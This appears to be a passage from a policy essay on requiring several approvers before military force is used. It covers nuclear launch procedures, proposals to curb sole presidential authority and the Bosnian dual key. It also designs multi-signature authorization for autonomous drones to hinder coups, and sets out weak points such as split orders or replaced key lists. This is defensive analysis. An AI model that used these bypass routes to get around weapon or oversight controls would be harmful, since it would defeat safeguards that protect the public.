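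Requiring unanimity makes approval harder to buy but obstruction easier. Poland's chamber had around 170 deputies. Under unanimity, a king who wanted approval had to win over all of them, while a foreign power that wanted paralysis needed only one. Under majority voting, each needed about half. A state that fears its own president should therefore make approval expensive to buy, but if it requires unanimity, a foreign enemy could keep its air defenses from firing by bribing one person.

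Objecting was harder for a Roman tribune than for a Polish deputy. The tribune had to object in person, in front of a crowd, and then go on living in the city. By the later seventeenth century a deputy could shout his protest, give no reason and leave. Polish reformers tried to separate justified objections from those made for private gain, but nobody could agree on who would judge. Requiring the objector to stay and answer questions is milder than judging his reasons, and it would probably have saved the Sejm of 1652 if Siciński, the deputy who objected, could have been found. Punishing objectors is riskier, because any penalty heavy enough to deter a bribed objector would also deter an honest but frightened one.

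The two release clauses differed in who could invoke them and when they ended. Someone else had to appoint a Roman dictator, and he had to leave office within six months. This worked for about three centuries, but it could not stop a general like Sulla, who already occupied the city and could write his own terms. A Polish confederation needed nobody's permission and had no fixed end, so whoever had the most soldiers could use it. In 1792 a few magnates who hated the new constitution proclaimed a confederation at Targowica, although the constitution had outlawed both confederations and the veto. The Russian army invaded in their support, and the second partition of Poland followed the next year.

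## Requiring several people to authorize an attack

Engineers can build a weapon so that it will not fire until several people have acted. They have done this for decades with nuclear weapons, and the American land-based missile force has publicly described its procedure in some detail.

### From the president's order to the launch

The procedure begins with a conference call between the president and his advisers. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the next steps from documents and interviews with former officials. The president picks a plan from a prepared list, or asks for a new one if there is time. He proves his identity with a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit", which he or a military aide carries. The Pentagon's command center then turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. The message contains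 the plan, the launch time, codes that let the crews check the message, and codes that unlock the missiles.

The message goes to launch crews in underground control centers. Each crew has two officers, and five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles. The officers take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, they enter the plan number and unlock the missiles. At the appointed time, they turn their launch keys together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes an older control center where the key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

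When a crew turns its keys, it only sends a vote to the missiles, which launch once votes have arrived from two different crews. A crew can also try to block a launch, but other crews acting together can override it, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. If every underground crew were compromised, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio.

A launch requires two of the five crews, and both officers in each of those crews must agree. Four officers are therefore enough if they make up two full crews. Knight-Boyle points out that six refusals might not prevent a launch, because three whole crews could refuse and leave two willing ones. Four refusals would prevent one if they came from four different crews, at least until the aircraft took over.

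With the invented probabilities of the five-officer example, the structure lets through 6.7% of wrongful orders, and only about one legitimate order in 2,400 fails. A simple three-of-five rule needs five people instead of ten but does worse on both counts. These figures assume that the officers can recognize a wrongful order, which a launch crew usually can't.

### What the locks guard against

The paired keys are one application of the two-person rule. Under this rule, nobody may be alone with the means to arm or launch a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule works only if people follow it. In 2013 the Air Force punished launch officers at two bases for leaving the blast door of their control center open while one of them slept. Crew members may nap, but both must be awake when the door is open, according to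 *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a weapon. The people who guard the weapon do not have the code, so they cannot arm it even if all of them conspire, and neither can a thief. According to Dumbacher's Council on Foreign Relations article *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, the United States has used these locks since the 1960s. Unlike the two-person rule, which stops a lone officer, the lock also stops a whole crew or base from acting without an order.

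The Air Force also screens its launch officers through the Personnel Reliability Program, which looks for those who might launch without an order. Wiese writes that the program also removes officers who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. That makes sense for a force that has to convince an enemy it will retaliate, but it makes the remaining officers less likely to act as a distributed veto.

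### Nobody can veto the president

Nearly every step in this procedure is authentication, which checks that an order comes from the person entitled to give it but not whether the order is right. Only the president can give authorization, the decision that force may be used. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, states that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, helps authenticate the order and makes sure the president understands its consequences, but is not in the chain of command.

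This arrangement began as a check on generals. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the written order to bomb Hiroshima. In August 1945, according to Knight-Boyle, President Truman took control of any further use of atomic bombs, probably in part because others had made so many of the decisions. In 1948 the National Security Council made the president's authority written policy.

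The law requires members of the military to disobey an illegal order. But a crew underground does not know why the order came or whether an attack is under way, and officers presume that an order received through the proper channels is legal. So refusal would most likely come from the senior officers at the command center or the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked the president questions before doing anything. He thought it implausible, though not impossible, that such officers would carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

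Officials have twice tried to add an informal check on the president's power to order a nuclear attack. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behavior, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. At the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, similarly asked to be called. Officers had no duty to follow either instruction, and the president could have dismissed either man if he had known. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a demented president could start a nuclear war that "no one could forestall, veto, or stop".

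American policy also leaves the decision to humans. Dumbacher worked on a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. But this still allows one person to make the decision alone. A drone force built on the same lines would stop a mutinous captain but obey a president who wanted to storm the legislature.

### Proposals for a second vote

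In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed requiring two officials besides the president to certify an order for a nuclear first strike. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy. The rule would not apply while the country was under attack. They argued that this would protect the president's authority as well as limit it, because officers who doubted a strange order would have a lawful way to resolve their doubts instead of choosing between obedience and mutiny. They returned to the subject in *The President and the Bomb* (2018).

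Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want to require Congress's approval for a nuclear first strike. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), the latest version of a bill that dates from the Obama administration, would forbid federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized that strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has hit the United States, its territories or certain allies. The president would therefore need confirmation from both officials to retaliate without Congress's approval. The wording leaves it unclear whether the president could respond while enemy missiles were still in the air.

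The Arms Control Association describes another proposal, which would require agreement among the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* suggests a milder approach, in which lawyers from several departments would review every prepared strike plan in advance and the defense secretary would have to approve each one after consulting other senior officials.

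Critics worry most about delay. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that a nuclear arsenal must always work when the president orders it to and never otherwise, and that an enemy who expects Congress to delay may doubt that the arsenal would work when ordered. She also doubts that a divided Congress would approve a strike even with unlimited time. She would rather have presidents rehearse such decisions and officials consult Congress in peacetime. The objection about delay is strong for retaliation, where a president may have less than ten minutes to decide, but most reformers do not propose to restrict retaliation. It is weaker for a first strike, although a president who believed an enemy was about to launch would also be in a hurry.

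Knight-Boyle raises problems that are harder to solve. Somebody would have to decide whether the country was "under attack", and a dispute over that could confuse the chain of command at the worst moment. The second official might be dead or out of reach. Giving an unelected official a veto over an elected president is hard to reconcile with the Constitution, and an official the president appointed is a poor check on him anyway. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, and regards that as an argument against the weapons.

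The objection about appointment seems the most damaging to Betts and Waxman's plan. A president can dismiss the defense secretary and the attorney general, so their signatures may add little independence. The plan could still help by giving officers at the command center a simple legal ground for refusing an order that lacks the certificates. The speaker of the House would be a more independent choice, because the president cannot fire the speaker and the two may belong to rival parties. None of these proposals looks close to adoption. Dumbacher notes that few members of Congress have signed on to the bills limiting a first strike.

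### Two keys in Bosnia

During the Bosnian war, the UN and NATO could each veto NATO air strikes. The UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO had the aircraft. In June 1993 the Security Council allowed NATO members to use air power, in close coordination with the UN, to support the peacekeepers around six towns it had declared "safe areas". From that August, officials described this joint control as a "dual key".

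A request to protect peacekeepers under fire went from the unit to UN headquarters in Sarajevo and then to Zagreb. There it needed the approval of the force commander and, for most of the period, of Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's civilian representative. NATO's southern commander in Naples held its key. Larger attacks, meant to punish or deter, needed political decisions at a higher level. The keyholders controlled the scope of an attack as well as whether it happened. When NATO bombed the Udbina airfield in Serb-held Croatia in November 1994, the UN agreed only to strikes on the runway, and the parked planes survived.

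The UN and NATO ran very different risks. After NATO bombed an ammunition depot near the Bosnian Serb capital in May 1995, Serb forces took several hundred UN peacekeepers hostage. Six weeks later they attacked Srebrenica, a safe area held by a few hundred Dutch troops. The Dutch asked for air support several times from 6 July, and their superiors refused or delayed. On the evening of 10 July the UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, decided to wait until morning. He and Akashi approved a request around noon on the 11th, and two Dutch jets dropped bombs that afternoon. Serb forces threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners, the Dutch government asked for the air attacks to stop, and the town fell the same day. Over the following days, Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

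It is hard to know whether earlier bombing would have saved the town. The Dutch were few, and governments with troops in Bosnia feared for them, so some of the reluctance to bomb would have existed even if one approval had been enough. But requiring several approvals let reluctant officials delay a decision at several points, and no one had to approve doing nothing.

Later that month the Secretary-General removed Akashi from the air-strike process and gave the UN key to General Janvier. The allies also agreed beforehand which kinds of attack on a safe area would bring a heavy response. When a mortar shell killed about 40 people at a Sarajevo market on 28 August, General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, turned the UN key while Janvier was away. NATO started bombing on 30 August and continued for more than two weeks. Both organizations still had to agree, but a soldier close to the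 events now held the UN's key and knew roughly when to use it.

Bosnia is evidence that a second key can stop force when separate organizations hold the keys. It also shows a risk of requiring approval from both of two keyholders. The UN refused because it genuinely feared for its own people, and no one else could supply the missing approval.

### Small groups of weapons or several approvers

The appendix to *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes two ways to stop one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. Forethought presents both as preliminary and is unsure which rules would work best. An army could keep its ordinary chain of command and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so a general who wanted a large force would have to go through those officers. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act together but obey only orders that several people had approved,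 with more approvers required for larger changes in strategic objective. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

Dividing the weapons among officers is familiar and lets each officer respond to an attack quickly, without consulting anyone. It protects poorly against a leader who needs only part of the force. If 50 officers each command 20 drones and a plot needs 200 drones, the leader must find ten willing officers. If each officer would independently go along with probability 0.3, the leader has a 96% chance of finding at least ten. The officers who refuse would still command hundreds of drones, so the plot's success would depend on whether they used them to stop him. A single officer could also misuse 20 drones without anyone's approval.

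Requiring several approvers covers small attacks as well as large ones, and unlike dividing command among many officers, it does not leave loyal officers to fight disloyal ones. But it is slower, and the approvers become obvious targets for bribery or arrest. The two designs can be combined by having each officer command a small group of machines that will not arm without outside approval.

The appendix also recommends a remote off-switch with hard-coded rules, so that it works even if the AI misbehaves. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Forethought's policy post adds geofencing, which limits where a weapon will operate. None of these proposals specifies what an approver would sign.

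### One order, from request to release

Suppose an army wants to use drones against artillery that is shelling a border town. Once launched, the drones find and attack targets on their own. Different bodies appointed the army's five holders, and any three of them must approve the use of the drones. The commander who wants the attack writes and signs the order. His signature shows where the order came from but doesn't count toward the three approvals.

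Each holder can approve an order with a separate digital signature, a number that a device computes from the exact text of the order and the holder's secret key. If anyone changes a single digit of the order, the signatures no longer match it. Each drone stores only the public keys that match the holders' secret keys. These let it check signatures but not make them, so an enemy who captures a drone learns nothing that would help him sign an order. Splitting a single launch code among the holders with Shamir's method would be simple, but whoever combined the pieces would have the whole code and could reuse it, a problem that separate signatures avoid.

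| Part of the order | Example | What each drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A box 4 km by 3 km around the guns | That it is inside the box before it arms |
| Time | 14:00 to 16:00 today | Its own clock |
| Target class | Artillery and ammunition trucks | What its cameras and software recognize |
| Weapons | Twelve drones, by serial number | That its own number is on the list |
| Order number | A number valid for one use | That it has not already acted on this order |
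| Approvals | The commander and any three holders | That all four signatures match the text |

Listing the drones individually matters because a drone cannot detect how many others have taken off. An order for "twelve drones" could launch every drone that received it.

The commander sends the order at 13:20. The five holders also receive a picture of the area from an intelligence service he doesn't control. One holder asks whether people still live in a farmhouse inside the box, and the commander redraws the box to exclude it. This changes the text of the order, so the two holders who had already signed must sign again. The third approval arrives at 13:50. The drones check the order before takeoff and need no further radio contact, which is useful if the enemy is jamming radio signals.

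At 14:50 one of the signers learns that refugees are crossing the box and withdraws her signature. With two approvals left, the order lapses unless another holder signs, so one person can interrupt this attack but cannot stop the whole force from operating. Seven drones have already struck, but the other five receive the cancellation and turn back.

If the enemy had jammed that message, the five drones would have carried on until 16:00. The army could program them to return unless they received a fresh signal every few minutes, but then the enemy could call off any attack by jamming that signal. Against a foreign army, a short expiry time is probably better. For any use inside the country, the drones should require the repeated signal, since a cancelled attack there is usually less dangerous than one nobody can stop. An off-switch for the entire fleet should follow the same three-of-five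 rule as an attack, so that nobody can disarm the country by bribing one person.

The holders in this example approve a box and a type of target, and the drone's software chooses the particular gun. An order covering the entire country for a year, with "any person" as the target class, would pass every check in the table, so the drones need built-in limits. Three approvals might cover at most twelve drones, 20 square kilometers and two hours, with four approvals for anything larger. The appendix's idea of asking for more approvers when the strategic objective changes is sensible, but a drone cannot measure an objective. It can measure area, time and number of weapons, and check whether the box lies within its own country's borders.

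Location may be the most useful of these. An order to attack a place inside the country could need approval from four of five people, followed by a 30-minute wait in which a duty judge may cancel it. On the figures used earlier, the four-of-five rule lets through 3.1% of wrongful orders. If the judge independently missed 30% of those, just under 1% would go ahead. These requirements would replace the outright ban on domestic use, since invaders may be inside the border and a drone can't reliably tell them from citizens.

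A commander could still get around the limits by splitting one large operation into 20 small orders. The drones would carry out every order, because each is valid by itself. To prevent this, the holders' signing devices would have to keep a shared running total and require a fourth approval once it passed a limit.

### How feasible this is

Checking digital signatures is easy, since small processors can do it in milliseconds and banks and phones do it all day. Position and time are harder to verify because an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation, and a drone with the wrong position will apply the authorization to the wrong area. Backup sensors reduce this risk. Recognizing the target class is the least dependable check because it relies on the same software that might mistake a tractor for a gun. As with the drone squadron described earlier, anyone who can replace the software or the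 list of keys can bypass every check.

Staffing would cost more than the electronics. Filling one seat around the clock takes about five people, so five seats need roughly 25, plus secure rooms in different places. That should be feasible for an air force that already keeps pairs of officers underground day and night. A small army might share the holders among several units, but they would be busier and easier to overwhelm.

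The half-hour delay in the example is tolerable for a planned strike on guns that have been firing all morning. It is too long when a missile will land in four minutes, so a commander facing one would need permission in advance.

The political obstacle is larger than the technical one. Presidents have accepted locks and paired keys on nuclear weapons because they ensure that nobody else can launch. A rule that also binds the president takes away some of his power, and no American president has agreed to one for nuclear weapons. Legislatures could write such a rule into the laws that fund the drones, as Markey's bill tries to do through its ban on spending.

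Domestic use of the weapons is the most promising place to start requiring several signatures. Whitlark's objection about speed is weak there, because someone planning to occupy a parliament chooses when to act, and a lawful domestic operation can usually wait half an hour for a fourth signature. Armed forces could adopt the domestic rule without slowing their response to a foreign attack, as long as the enemy stayed outside the border.

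## Which decisions leave time for several approvals when rivals move faster

The strongest objection to a distributed veto is that an enemy who needs no approvals can act faster. If one army's drones wait for three signatures while the other's attack as soon as a camera recognizes a tank, the second army shoots first day after day, and the first may lose the war, along with the constitution the signatures were meant to protect. The objection is correct wherever collecting approvals takes longer than the decision can wait, and how often that happens depends on the kind of decision.

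### Thirty seconds

A missile that flies at 1 km per second lands 30 seconds after radar detects it 30 km away. If each officer needs 15 seconds to look at the screen and press a button, three officers need 45 seconds to act one after another, which is too long, but only 15 to act at the same time.

Even then the fit is tight, because the defenders cannot spend all 30 seconds deciding. The radar needs a moment to confirm that the dot is a missile, and the interceptor has to reach it at a safe distance. Let R be the distance at which the radar sees the missile, r the distance at which the defenders want to hit it, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's average speed and s the seconds needed to confirm the track. The time left for deciding is then

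(R − r)/v − r/u − s

Suppose radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying at 1 km per second, and the defenders want to hit it 5 km away. The missile reaches that point in 25 seconds. An interceptor that also averages 1 km per second needs 5 seconds to get there, and confirming the track takes 4, which leaves 16 seconds for approval. If three people review the decision simultaneously and take 15 seconds, they finish with one second to spare. Against slower weapons, the same radar and interceptor leave much more time.

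| Threat first seen at 30 km | Speed | Time to impact | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 1 km per second | 30 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Cruise missile | 250 m per second | 2 minutes | 91 seconds |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m per second | 10 minutes | Just over 8 minutes |

Detecting a target farther away helps as much as facing a slower one. A radar that detected the fast missile at 60 km would leave 46 seconds, enough for three officers to answer in turn. A state can therefore gain time for approvals by buying better radars or placing them farther forward, which it would want to do anyway.

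Asking more people than the rule requires also saves time. Suppose each officer has an 80% chance of answering within the 16 seconds. If three officers must all answer, the chance that they do so in time is only 51%. If any three of five are enough, the chance rises to 94%, which is higher than with a single officer. This advantage disappears if the enemy fires 20 missiles at once and the officers have to approve each interception separately, because they would need to give 60 answers in 16 seconds.

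### Whether a quick approval is worth having

People can respond in time and still make the wrong decision. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, an air defense system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing, but men in the control room told the captain that it was descending toward the ship. The captain of the *Sides*, a smaller American warship nearby, was watching the same aircraft and later said he had decided it was no threat. Requiring approval from the *Sides* would have been a better check than requiring several approvals from inside the *Vincennes*, because the people on the *Sides* had their own equipment and had reached their own conclusion.

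In 2003 a US Army battery of Patriot air defense missiles shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the operators accepted that. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an American fighter for an enemy missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, although both aviators survived. People approved these shots, and two more officers reading the same screen would probably have made the same mistake. Calling another ship or an air traffic controller might have revealed the error, but that takes a minute or more.

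When a missile leaves 16 seconds to respond, several approvals are possible but would add very little. Armed forces accepted this long ago, and both Patriot and Aegis have modes in which the system can fire at incoming missiles by itself while operators watch. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts some such weapons from review by senior officials. To qualify, a weapon must have a human supervisor, defend a particular place or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and target objects rather than people.

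An interceptor that can only hit fast objects in the sky is nearly useless in a coup, because it can't occupy a parliament or arrest a rival. A plotter needs machines that can find people, enter buildings and hold a street, and decisions to send out such machines usually leave more time for approvals. So the weapons with the best case for skipping approvals are mostly the ones that threaten a constitution least. But an automatic gun that shoots down small drones, for example, could also fire at a crowd. Its software would have to ignore people, and somebody other than its commander would have to control that software.

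### Decisions that can wait longer

Drones attacking ground targets leave more time for approval than air defense and less than planned strikes. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The figure shows how much a modern army depends on drones, but not that it has to remove the person, since human pilots steer a large share of these drones by video. Jamming is a better argument for autonomy, because a pilot who loses the radio link cannot approve anything. Both sides have responded with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, and with software that completes the approach to a target the pilot has already picked. A person still chooses the target in both cases, though software that also chose it would be useful in more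 situations, such as searching an area that no cable reaches.

Jamming affects when people can approve an attack more than whether they can. A drone that flies 20 km at 100 km per hour takes 12 minutes to arrive. If the radio works, three holders can study the target and send their approvals during the flight, which adds no delay. If the enemy is jamming the target area, the approvals have to arrive before the drone loses contact. Holders who need ten minutes would delay the attack by up to ten minutes if the drone waited on the ground, and by less if it flew to a point just outside the jammed area and waited there. Ten minutes can be too long if the target is a truck that will soon drive away, but it hardly matters for a bridge or a dug-in gun.

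Cyber defenders have plenty of time to get several approvals before striking back at an attacker's network, but they have to block hostile traffic or disconnect an infected computer within seconds. In 2017 the NotPetya malware reportedly disabled the network of a large Ukrainian bank in less than a minute. Software should do the blocking and disconnecting without asking anybody, and a mistake usually does little harm because an administrator can reconnect the machine. The exceptions are computers that run hospitals or power stations, where even a brief disconnection can kill. Before striking back, the defenders have to work out who attacked them, which can take days, and the attack may have come through an innocent company's computers.

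Planned strikes leave hours or days for several approvals. Their targets are often buildings, which do not move, so a delay does little harm, while a mistake can be terrible. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the Pentagon announced an investigation early in 2026 into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more software might help with such errors, for example by comparing a target list with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This use of AI would speed up checking and leave the decision with people, which may be the best answer to commanders who complain that careful review is slow.

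Sending an armed unit into a city usually takes hours, because somebody has to brief it, load it and move it. Even in Seoul, where President Yoon was in a hurry, troops landed 73 minutes after he declared martial law. They would have landed after about 33 minutes if Colonel Kim had not held up the helicopters, which is still enough time for three phone calls. Machines stored inside the city could be on the street within minutes, so a government that wants time for approvals should also keep armed robots well away from its parliament.

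| Decision | Time available | What several people can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a fast missile | Seconds | Switching on automatic defense for one place and a few hours |
| Drone attack under jamming | Minutes to hours before losing contact, none afterward | The area, the time and the type of target |
| Cyber defense | Seconds to block an attack, hours or days to strike back | General rules for blocking, and every counterattack |
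| Planned strike | Hours to days | Each strike |
| Sending armed machines into a city | Usually half an hour to several hours | Each deployment |

These times are rough estimates, and an enemy will try to shorten them. An army that requires several approvals for planned strikes but not for urgent ones also gives its commanders a reason to call every strike urgent.

### How fear loosens control on both sides

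The enemy's speed, which we have treated as fixed so far, also depends on what each side expects of the other. A government may drop approvals merely because it suspects that its rival will. Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep several approvals on their attack drones. Each most prefers that both keep them, because then neither falls behind and both avoid accidents and coups. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one government, and the rival's ranking is the same.

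| | Rival keeps approvals | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approvals | 4 | 0 |
| Drop them | 3 | 2 |

If the government thinks the rival will keep its approvals with probability p, keeping its own is worth 4p on average. Dropping them is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping them is better only when p is above two-thirds, so a government that sees more than a one-in-three chance of the rival dropping its approvals will drop its own. If the rival makes the same calculation, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, even though neither made a mistake given what it believed.

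Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who will catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Reassurance helps here because a government confident that its rival will keep approvals has no reason to drop its own. It stops helping if dropping approvals alone brings a large advantage. If that payoff were 5 instead of the 3 in the table, the government would do better by dropping approvals whatever its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and only an agreement with some penalty attached could hold. But if keeping approvals is only a small disadvantage in battle, the payoff for keeping them alone might be 3 instead of 0, and the government should keep them whatever its rival does.

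The race argument is only as strong as the advantage that speed brings, which varies widely between the decisions in the earlier table. Speed brings a large advantage in air defense, where approvals would have been nearly useless anyway, and a small one in planned strikes. Attacks on moving targets under jamming are the hard case, because minutes matter and the attacking machines could also be used against people at home.

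Approvals are also hard for rivals to verify, and a government that cannot see its rival's rules will tend to assume the worst about them. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs three signatures looks just like one that needs none, and its owner can change that requirement overnight with a software update. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that even in current wars, public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack.

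American officials made arguments of this kind several times in 2026. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and Bloomberg later obtained the text. It says current systems have a human in the loop who starts actions, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It reasons that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The passage comes from a chapter about the future and does not itself permit such systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for what happens. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

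When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his counter-drone memorandum of 5 November, which updated the September one, told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force in charge of such equipment. Small drones have been flying over American military bases, some in coordinated swarms, so there is real reason to worry. But under this rule, officials who refuse a request must explain themselves to a task force whose job is to get the equipment into use. If officials don't have to report bad approvals in a similar way, approving is the easier choice. A fairer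 rule would record mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals.

### Replies to the race argument

When there is no time to approve each shot, people can approve the deployment of a weapon instead. Three of five approvers might switch on the automatic defense of one air base for six hours and allow it to fire only at objects that approach faster than 400 meters per second. It would not fire at airliners, which cruise at about 250 meters per second, or at cruise missiles, which fly at about the same speed. The crew would have around 91 seconds to deal with a cruise missile, so they could approve each shot. Against faster missiles, the system would respond as quickly as an enemy system that needs no approvals.

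People who switch on an autonomous weapon give up some control, because they may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, even if three of them approve it together. They can judge whether the base is under threat and whether airliners are due to pass overhead, but they can't judge each target that later appears on the screen. Human control therefore depends mostly on the limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate. When a doctrine mentions "human monitoring", the important question is who set those limits beforehand and how narrow they were.

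Rival states can also agree to limits that bind them both. An agreement on how many people must approve an attack would be almost impossible to check, but some other limits are easier to observe. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, ban unpredictable ones, and restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people would not affect missile defense, and it would cover the machines a plotter would most want. States could still cheat, but a weapon that hunts people leaves victims and wreckage that investigators can examine, unlike a secret change in approval rules.

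The argument that rivals move faster is weakest when a government uses force at home. A president who wants to send armed robots into his own capital cannot claim that a foreign power will get its robots there first if three people must approve the order. He could point to terrorists or to foreign agents behind a riot, sometimes correctly, but ordinary police can respond to those within minutes without the extra approvals, because the rule would apply only to automated weapons.

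The only real race at home is a coup. Plotters who have seized a few hundred drones will not wait for approvals, and a lawful government whose own drones need four approvals may lose the capital before the fourth arrives. If the plotters' drones have the same rule built in, it slows the plotters at least as much, since they probably control fewer of the people who can approve. The rule hurts the government only when the plotters have machines without it. This is a reason to build the rule into every armed machine in the country, including those of intelligence services and private companies, rather than to exempt the army's.

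### What states agreed in November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before October, a group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but had not decided whether it should be legally binding. That month a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva for five days in November. Seven countries, led by Brazil, Austria and others, proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and 98 states supported a binding instrument by the middle of the week, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according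 to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement remained open. The secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

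The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The majority could instead write a treaty through the UN General Assembly, where states vote. Opponents of nuclear weapons did that in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined their treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would do little to reduce the fears driving the arms race, although it might make such weapons less respectable and harder to sell.

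Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that they had agreed that AI should not authorize major military operations on its own. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke more cautiously of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech news site also asks whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every attack. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

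The understanding is not very reassuring as it stands. It would also let a general approve a month of autonomous attacks with one signature. Still, it covers more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and the two governments could add the details if they wanted to.

### The Pentagon's directive and the defense bill

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never clearly defined the phrase. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review new autonomous weapons, and the president appoints all three. The deputy secretary of defense can waive their review when there is an urgent military need. So even during development, when there are months to decide, the approvers lack the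 independence that a distributed veto requires.

A White House memorandum known as NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed no later than the autumn of 2026. News coverage up to early December does not appear to include any announcement of a new version. The Pentagon may still have updated the directive, since it revised its targeting doctrine in April and the public learned of that only later. The most important question about the new text will be whether it keeps the senior review, and for which weapons.

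Congress may put some of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which sets policy for the armed forces. According to the committee's summary, the draft would write the existing review process into statute and set standards for testing and human judgment. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, allow manual control if something fails, and keep records of how they chose targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses, and AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its sponsors evidently did not think that supervision would make the country lose its lead.

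A separate bill that U.S. senators introduced that month would require that people can supervise a weapon and end its attack, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. A designer who builds a drone that cannot receive messages in flight could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for it. Testing may be limited, because the committee draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

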